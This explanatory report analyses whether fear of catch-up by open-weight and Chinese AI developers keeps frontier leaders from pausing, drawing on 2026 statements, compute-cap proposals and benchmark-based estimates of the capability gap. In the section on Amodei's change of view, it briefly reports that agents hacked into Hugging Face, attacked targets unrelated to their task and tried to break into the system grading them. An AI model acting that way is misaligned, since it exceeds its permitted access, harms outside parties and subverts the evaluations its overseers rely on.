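# Catch-up by open-weight and rival developers as a reason for AI leaders not to pause

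## What a frontier pause is and why leaders fear being caught

A frontier pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems that would surpass the frontier, the highest level of capability any AI developer has reached. During a pause, companies could still sell their existing models and train weaker ones. Supporters want the time mainly for research on keeping AI systems safe and under human control.

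For years, support for a pause came mostly from critics of the industry. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers acknowledged that competitive pressure was too intense for any company to slow down alone.

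That pressure comes partly from followers, the developers or countries behind the frontier that are trying to catch up. If a leader (a developer or country at the frontier) stops while followers continue, its advantage shrinks and may vanish. Equalization is this closing of the capability gap. Most of the dispute concerns the United States, home of the leading companies, and China, home of their closest foreign followers.

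### Compute, methods and open weights

The AI models at issue consist largely of a huge set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by running data through the model repeatedly, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the processing power that does this work, and engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on limiting large training runs, describes the total used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do. According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three hundred times as much, 3 × 10²⁴, to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.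 Runs of that size need large data centers, which inspectors can find and count. This is the appeal of a compute cap, a legal or agreed limit on the computation that may go into training one model.

Capability also depends on how well a developer uses its compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that gives the same capability for less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency doubles, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP can build what would once have taken 2 × 10²⁴. Finke (2026) therefore concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap in a treaty does not pause AI development, even when it is below the amounts in common use, because data and algorithms keep improving.

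An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi-K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, called it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and over 180,000 models derived from them. A pause agreement among companies would not cover copies that other people had already downloaded.

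Followers also benefit from diffusion, the flow of knowledge from leaders through publication, imitation, hiring, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has repeatedly traced distillation of its models to Chinese labs, though scaling01 concedes that it is uncertain how much those labs gain from this.

### Three arrangements

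People use the word "pause" for arrangements that treat the gap very differently.

In a leader-only halt, the developers at the frontier stop and everyone else continues. This happens when a company stops voluntarily or a government restrains only its own industry. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a variant in a June 2026 post, quoted in Willison (2026), in which the company with the top-ranked model would not use that model for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard saw this leveling as a benefit because it would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power, although he would prefer not to slow AI down at all.

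A universal freeze stops every developer where it stands.

Under a common cap, everyone may train up to a limit below the leaders' present level. The draft treaty on superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Its drafters set the limit that low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists four proposals with strict ceilings on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The choice of ceiling determines whether a cap pushes leaders back or only limits how much further they can go.

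Suppose the leader scores 100 on a hypothetical capability scale, the follower scores 88, and each has been gaining 2 points a month. If only the leader pauses and the follower keeps its pace, the follower catches up in six months and is 12 points ahead after a year. If every developer pauses, the gap stays at 12 points for as long as they all comply.

Under a common cap, suppose a training run at the cap produces a 94-point model with today's methods, and that better methods, available to both developers, add half a point a month. The follower gains its usual 2 points a month until it reaches the cap in month four, at 96 points. After that it can improve only as fast as the methods do, so it reaches 100 in month twelve. The leader keeps its old 100-point model, but any new model it trained under the cap before month twelve would be worse. From then on, both improve together at half a point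 a month.

| Months since the start | Leader-only halt | Universal freeze | Common cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 12 | −12 | 12 | 0 |

*The leader's advantage in points in the invented example; a minus sign means that the follower is ahead.*

The result for the cap depends on both sides having the same methods. If the leader had secret techniques worth 3 points at equal compute, the gap would settle at 3 points. A follower can also benefit from the cap without signing the treaty. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a single training run at the limit, which would put it roughly level with the leading signatories.

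A unilateral slowdown is a milder version of the leader-only halt. If the leader in the example cut its pace to 1 point a month, the follower would catch up after a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown instead, arguing that it need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead (Amodei, 2026).

### The argument against pausing

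The equalization argument has three premises and a conclusion about behavior, which needs evidence of its own:

1. Followers keep improving after the leader stops.
2. They improve fast enough to matter within the length of the pause.
3. Losing the lead costs the leader money or security.
4. The leader therefore refuses to pause, or demands terms that protect its position.

According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that a slowdown would need a credible global mechanism, since less cautious actors could otherwise use a moratorium to catch up or secure an advantage.

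Evidence suggests that followers would keep improving even if compute were scarce. Chinese companies turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions when US export controls cut them off from the best chips, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computation past innovations took and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

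These findings leave open how much of a follower's progress would continue without the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little compute to become more efficient. It can out-innovate its richer rivals, copy their innovations, or use their models, for instance by training on data those models generate. Only out-innovating them gives it a chance of overtaking. A follower that mainly copies would slow down as it ran out of things to copy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a purely American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

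Whether followers can catch up during a pause has to be measured and modeled, and it depends on how long the pause lasts. A follower that needs a year to catch up poses little threat to a leader that pauses for three months, but a decisive threat to one that pauses for five years.

The claim that a leader loses by being caught needs market data where the loss is financial. Much less can be measured where the loss is to security, and that case rests largely on analogy and strategic reasoning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also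 matter. Defenders of the argument need to answer these questions, because a rival can close the gap on a benchmark without any shift in power.

Leaders who fear being caught might demand terms for a pause rather than refuse one, though the catch-up argument is often quoted as if it proved refusal. Anthropic said in its June report that it would slow down or pause only if other frontier labs verifiably did so too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. A company with that position objects to a pause by leaders alone but might accept a universal one. Fear of being caught may also not be the only obstacle. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons include the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be built safely. A guarantee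 against catch-up would not address the last two.

### Lag and catch-up time

Much of the disagreement about how quickly followers can catch up comes from confusing two quantities. Lag, which some papers call the raw lead, is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project estimated that China lagged the United States by roughly four to eight months in 2026, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

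The difference comes from diffusion. Suppose the follower in the invented example gets 1 of its 2 monthly points from its own research and 1 from what it picks up from the leader, and that the second part shrinks in proportion to the gap. When the leader halts, the follower at first gains 2 points a month. It gains 1.5 a month with 6 points left to cover and little more than 1 near the end, so it needs over eight months to close a six-month lag. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses the same mechanism in a fuller model. There, a follower six months behind draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the 12-month result illustrates the mechanism but does not confirm the figure.

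Lag is also a poor gauge once a pause has begun. In the simple version of the example, the follower keeps gaining 2 points a month while the leader is halted. It has 92 points after two months and 98 after five, and in both cases the leader reached the same level six months earlier. An observer who tracked only the lag would see no change until the follower drew level.

In a universal freeze, the lag and the catch-up time move in opposite directions. The lag grows by a month every month because time passes. Catch-up time falls because both sides keep installing chips, so a party that resumed training in secret would have more of them to use. In Gan's calibration, it falls from 12 months at the start of the freeze to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader would therefore have less time to react, even though the gap in capability had stayed the same.

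Forecasts from current trends don't measure how quickly rivals would catch up during a pause. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match a strong American model of April 2026 nine to eleven months after its release, but the trend behind that estimate comes from a period when American companies kept advancing and Chinese companies could keep learning from them. If the leaders paused, Chinese companies would gradually lose that source of progress.

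### Commercial and strategic fears

Companies fear that their product will become a cheap commodity. A leader can charge a premium while its model does things that others cannot. Once followers match it, customers choose on price, and open-weight models add the most pressure because customers can run them on their own machines. The Asia Society notes that leading open-weight models are usually much smaller than closed frontier models and cost less to deploy. The sums at risk are large. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and ties roughly 40 percent of the stock market to it. However, investors do not punish every delay. In late November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next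 AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news. Six weeks is short compared with the followers' lag of several months, so this is weak evidence about a long pause.

The strategic fear is that a rival state will catch up. In a scenario for 2028, Anthropic describes a world in which Chinese AI has caught up with or overtaken America's, authoritarian regimes shape the rules, and the best models enable automated repression. Amodei gave a subtler version in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He said a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe, but if the two sides are evenly matched, each must worry both that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will dominate it. On this view, a lead gives a country time for safety work, but a leader that never uses that time gets no safety from it. The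 AI Futures Project would have the United States use its lead for safety, then speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

The two fears call for different protection. A law that bound every American company equally would remove the worry about domestic competitors but not the one about China. A free open-weight model as good as a paused company's best would damage that company's sales wherever it came from, but it might not put the company's country behind, because its government could download the model too.

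## What AI leaders and governments have said and done about pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the first prominent call for a pause, an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, soon told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China.

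In 2026, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He says the models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception, so developers would have learned little about later systems by researching their safety. As he now describes it, this objection had nothing to do with China.

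### A resignation and an essay

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about the value of time, and he gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

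The public argument began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts in which Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon also wrote that executives voiced fears in private that they toned down for the press. The first post drew 172 million views.

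Four days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
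3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei added that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have done so, not that companies halt training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He was therefore proposing a slowdown rather than a frontier pause, although much of the argument that followed treated the two as the same.

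### Slowing by no more than the lead

According to Bauschard, the essay states that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that if China led, it would run safety risks that American companies avoid, and that even if it avoided harm from those risks, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

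Under this rule, followers do catch up, but the leader still has room to slow down. It can use up its lead only once, and how much time that gives it depends on whether one counts the lag or the longer catch-up time.

Amodei also wanted to widen America's lead by holding China back. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to act against smuggling and remote use of data centers outside China, and to crack down on distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his prediction that such measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

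Anthropic had held this position for some time. In his earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead, and admitted that this was in tension with developing the technology carefully. He liked export controls because a country can stay ahead by holding back its adversary as well as by speeding up. In December 2025, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A month later, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named China as the country most likely to surpass the United States. Anthropic evidently did not take up the subject in September as an excuse to avoid a pause. But its record doesn't show how far its motives were about security rather than business, because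 weaker Chinese competitors would have helped it commercially throughout.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

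The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, objects that smugglers will still get chips to China, and that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or steal the models themselves. It adds that the plan requires the United States to hold back before it can know whether China will. That is true, but the damage is limited if the slowdown lasts no longer than the American lead and the United States can speed up again. Smuggling, renting and theft are a more serious problem because they would shrink the lead during the slowdown, and an American government that overestimated what remained could resume too late.

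### Endorsements and objections in the United States

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips that would be in less demand during a slowdown, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

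Their agreement was broad, but their only concrete promise was to let evaluators in, a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of progress. Altman also conceded that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approvals. In an interview summarized by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* ("The AI giants calling for a slowdown are bargaining with the US government"), Sacks described the frontier market as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, which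 he said led in market share, revenue growth and model capability. He said safety was their basic duty and they should not trade it for exemptions from antitrust or liability law.

Sacks has a point about competition at home. If two companies are well ahead of the rest, each mainly has to worry about the other, and two companies can restrain themselves more easily than twenty. But slowing down together carries a legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that subscribers sued within days over an alleged agreement to slow down. Sacks's answer also doesn't deal with China, since being free to slow down doesn't protect a company from a foreign follower that keeps going.

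Trump objected the day after the essay. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins." In remarks quoted by The Patriot Post, he also said the country could put up guardrails, but complained that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen." Doubt about the danger is a second, independent reason to refuse a pause, since it applies even if China joins.

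Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had gone further in August, arguing that any policy that slowed American model releases, even by a month, could add significant risk to American leadership and let foreign models race ahead. A month is between an eighth and a quarter of the lag that the AI Futures Project estimated, so his claim would be plausible if delaying a release by a month set the leader back by a month. But a company can continue its research while it holds back a finished model, and followers can't distill that model until they have access to it, so the delay might even slow the followers down.

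In June 2026, according to Parekh, the American government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This limited sales, not training, but a government that feared losing to China over a few weeks' delay would hardly have imposed one on its leading companies.

### Beijing's answer

China's Foreign Ministry replied to Amodei on September 14. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook aimed at containing China. Stan also treats a Commerce Ministry statement about American hegemony as a reply to Amodei, but ABC News and Global Times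 connect the ministry's comments with an earlier dispute over distillation.

These were objections to the terms, not a refusal to slow down, since nobody had made China an offer. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions on its chips, computing power and access to models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, raised the same difficulty. She asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power.

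Two Chinese researchers offered commercial explanations. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. Although a state newspaper chose which researchers to feature, and the Chinese government has an obvious interest in discrediting export controls, the commercial incentives they describe do exist.

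Leaders worry that they will lose first place if they pause, but followers also worry that a pause will keep them in second. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to any pacing deal that keeps it permanently behind, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Such pressure is also risky. Bauschard cites a warning from the research firm FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive advance. Amodei regards an overwhelming lead as a cushion, but China might see it as a reason to act before it is too late.

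In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the steps that the White House took during Xi Jinping's visit in late September toward setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### From pacing to a conditional pause

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

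Amodei was noticeably more relaxed about China than he had been in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes and endorses his answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that worry against the need for safety, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports the last point. It argues that model quality depends mostly on compute, of which America has far more, and that better methods discovered in one country soon reach the other. This argument supports safety measures that America can take without losing its lead, but not a long halt, during which the compute advantage would go unused.

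Part 2 still rejected a pause, but Amodei qualified this within weeks. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei supported a pause in frontier development only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against unilateral American delays.

These positions are hard to fully reconcile. Two of the reasons Amodei gave in November for continuing, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely, would still apply under a verified freeze that included China. If he would still accept such a freeze, either those reasons had come to matter less to him or they had never been decisive.

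Amodei makes another, less noticed conditional statement in Part 2. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." He attaches no condition about China. Taken literally, this means his judgment of the danger could override his fear of rivals catching up, and that in November he did not think the danger was great enough to stop.

### Delays that took place

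Leaders have already accepted some delay without any guarantee from their rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. In late November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth, including in its written safety policy, on the value of slowing down unilaterally.

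It is difficult to tell whether rivals gained. In the invented example, the leader would lose 3 of its 12 points by halting completely for six weeks. The loss from a real delay should be smaller, because a company that postpones one training run can keep improving its methods and preparing the next. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a loss of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in rank. Anthropic's delay is also too recent to have had visible effects.

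OpenAI's slowdown has had longer to affect the market, but the signs are ambiguous. Sacks still counted the company as half of a duopoly when he discussed the September proposals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written the same month, said that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI, citing two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf does not attribute Anthropic's lead to the delay of Astra, and those quarters must have begun well before August.

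These delays count against the strong form of the catch-up argument, that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. They are consistent with Amodei's rule that a leader can slow down by as much as it leads. According to ABC News, OpenAI also said it was holding off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which is a real sacrifice if safety work was the reason. But these delays were all short compared with the followers' lag, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do if a pause threatened to use up the whole lead.

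### The charge that a freeze protects the leaders

Many critics worry that a slowdown would widen the leaders' advantage. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that he is winning the race he wants to slow and that his company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, argue that the request for an antitrust exemption is a ruse. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different financial motive, since spending billions on a race for the largest models may not be the best pitch to investors.

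A pause cannot both close the gap between the leader and its rivals and preserve it, so these critics and the people who fear catch-up must be thinking of different kinds of pause, or different rivals. The catch-up argument applies if only the leader pauses, in which case the charge of entrenchment makes no sense. That charge does apply to a universal pause, which would leave the leader with the best product on the market for as long as it lasted.

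Both the leader and its rivals could object to a common cap. The leader eventually loses its advantage, but until then it can keep selling a model that the cap stops anyone else from training. Whether the cap protects the leader or exposes it to catch-up depends on how long the cap lasts and how far below the frontier it is set.

The charge of entrenchment fits Amodei's plan fairly well with regard to China, because he wants to slow down by no more than the lead over China while restricting its access to chips. Among American companies, the effect would depend on the details. Slowing every company's progress in the same proportion would preserve their order, while limiting only frontier models would let the companies behind catch up. Rules on testing before release would most affect open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. Palihapitiya's complaint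 is most persuasive when applied to these rules.

A slowdown limited to the United States could justify both complaints, because it might freeze the ranking of American companies while Chinese developers narrowed the gap with all of them.

Altman and Musk backed the proposal, which gives some reason to doubt that its whole purpose was to entrench Anthropic's lead. If it were, companies behind Anthropic should have objected, since a freeze would have kept them behind. Their support may also have been self-interested, because they risked little by agreeing to a slowdown whose limits nobody had yet set, and all the leading companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Even so, it counts against the claim that the plan served Anthropic alone.

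### Cause or convenient reason

A leader that refuses to pause because it fears catch-up would probably try to hold its rivals back and resist delays that use up much of its lead. It would probably also become more willing to pause once its rivals had to pause too.

Anthropic has worked to hold Chinese rivals back. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operated, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had done so. Turning away customers is better evidence that Anthropic means what it says than an essay is, but it is not conclusive, because the ban also protects Anthropic's products by making distillation harder.

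The events of 2026 show a mixed record on delay. The most informative question is whether leaders would become more willing to pause if their rivals were bound too, and so far the only evidence is what people have said. Amodei's December condition is what one would expect from someone whose main objection is catch-up. But he does not have to act on the promise until someone meets the condition, so a man who wanted never to pause might say the same thing, confident that China would not agree or that inspectors could not verify a freeze.

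Statements by interested parties show what terms an AI leader is prepared to name in public, and rivals, employees and legislators can later hold it to those terms. But such statements are poor evidence that the danger they describe is real. Zuckerberg's warning about a month's delay, for example, came from a man whose company would be subject to any such policy, so it has to be judged by measurements of the gap.

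Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption, which gave up a ready excuse. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposed any weakening of the existing liability rules, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's suspicion that companies wanted relief from liability in return for safety. Coxon's testimony is similar because he gave up his job to give it. If he is right that executives hide how frightened they are of AI, their public statements understate their reasons for slowing down, and something strong must be keeping them from doing so. That may be fear of being overtaken, or it may be the money.

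Fear of rivals catching up seems to be only one of the American government's reasons not to pause. Trump wants to stay ahead of China and also doubts that the dangers are real, and either belief would be enough for him to refuse. Anthropic's fear of catch-up appears to be sincere and to shape the terms it asks for, but Amodei has other reasons for continuing. A verified offer from Beijing to pause would show how much those other reasons matter. By early December 2026, the closest thing to such an offer was the hotline.

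## Measurements of the gap between leaders and followers

Applying Amodei's rule that democracies can slow AI development by as much as they lead requires an estimate of that lead. Researchers measure two relevant gaps. The open-closed gap, between the best open-weight models and the best models that companies keep on their own servers, matters mainly for commercial fears about pausing. Strategic fears depend mainly on the US–China gap, between the best models from each country.

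Open-weight models and Chinese models are only partly the same group, though people often quote one figure for how far both trail the leaders because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. In Epoch AI's database, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open. An American law could stop a successor to gpt-oss-120b but not a Chinese model, open or closed.

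### Tests, votes and indexes

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare scores on a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The result depends heavily on who picks the benchmark. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, its open-weight model from July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that Moonshot left out, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

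Preference rankings are based on votes by people who compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in rankings by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see) and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 on text in general. The votes measure what people like, which is close to what matters for the look of a web page, but few voters can check a long proof or spot a subtle security flaw.

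A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does so with item response theory, a method from school testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a simple version. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

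p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and scales the scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time.

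An index of this kind accounts for the difficulty of each test, and Epoch's can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. The weakness of such an index is that it reduces each model's results to one number. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) complains that an average can hide a single result that differs dramatically from the rest, and he advises against averaging when presenting the open models he helps build.

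### From points to months

Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 157.3 points on the ECI. The American frontier was at 156.2 on February 5, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and at 158.6 on March 5, with GPT-5.4 Pro. There are several ways to turn this into a lag:

1. Counting back to the last frontier model that K3 beats gives 5.3 months.
2. Counting back to the first frontier model that beats K3 gives 4.4 months.
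3. K3's score lies a little less than halfway between the two, so drawing a straight line between them gives 4.9 months.
4. Fable 5, at the top of the index in July, was 5.15 points ahead of K3. Since late 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that pace 5.15 points take 4.4 months.

These answers agree well, but they all treat the score as exact. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. By the second method, the lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top. A change in the lag of a month or two from one model to the next is therefore well within the error.

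scaling01 also drew trend lines through each country's frontier models and compared the lines, which put the lag at 6.1 months. This method gives less weight to one unusually good model. It would also be slow to register a real change of pace, so K3 may be either a lucky release or the beginning of a faster trend.

### The open-closed gap

Epoch AI's main estimate covers every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

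Epoch's headline estimate of a four-month lag is at the low end of what its own data support, because its rule for deciding when an open model has caught up favors followers. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When the open model had to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap in scores by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives a lag of nearly seven months.

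Epoch's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The gap had therefore grown slightly by the spring of 2026, or at least not shrunk. Lambert also saw no acceleration in catch-up when he wrote in February. He put the lag at a steady six months or so and thought a future lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely.

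The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a different conclusion in August. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks. They measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and find that this time halves from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

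Three eras are few for a trend, and this one depends on the choice of starting model and index. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it, 30 percent less than in the previous era. On Epoch's scores, the original R1 had already passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, as SemiAnalysis also found. Catch-up on these scores therefore did not speed up between the second and third eras.

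SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading lab makes a discovery and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. If that is right, an average lag combines periods just after a jump, when the gap is wide, with periods just before the next one, when it is narrow. A leader that paused would also give up the next jump, and such jumps have reopened the gap in the past.

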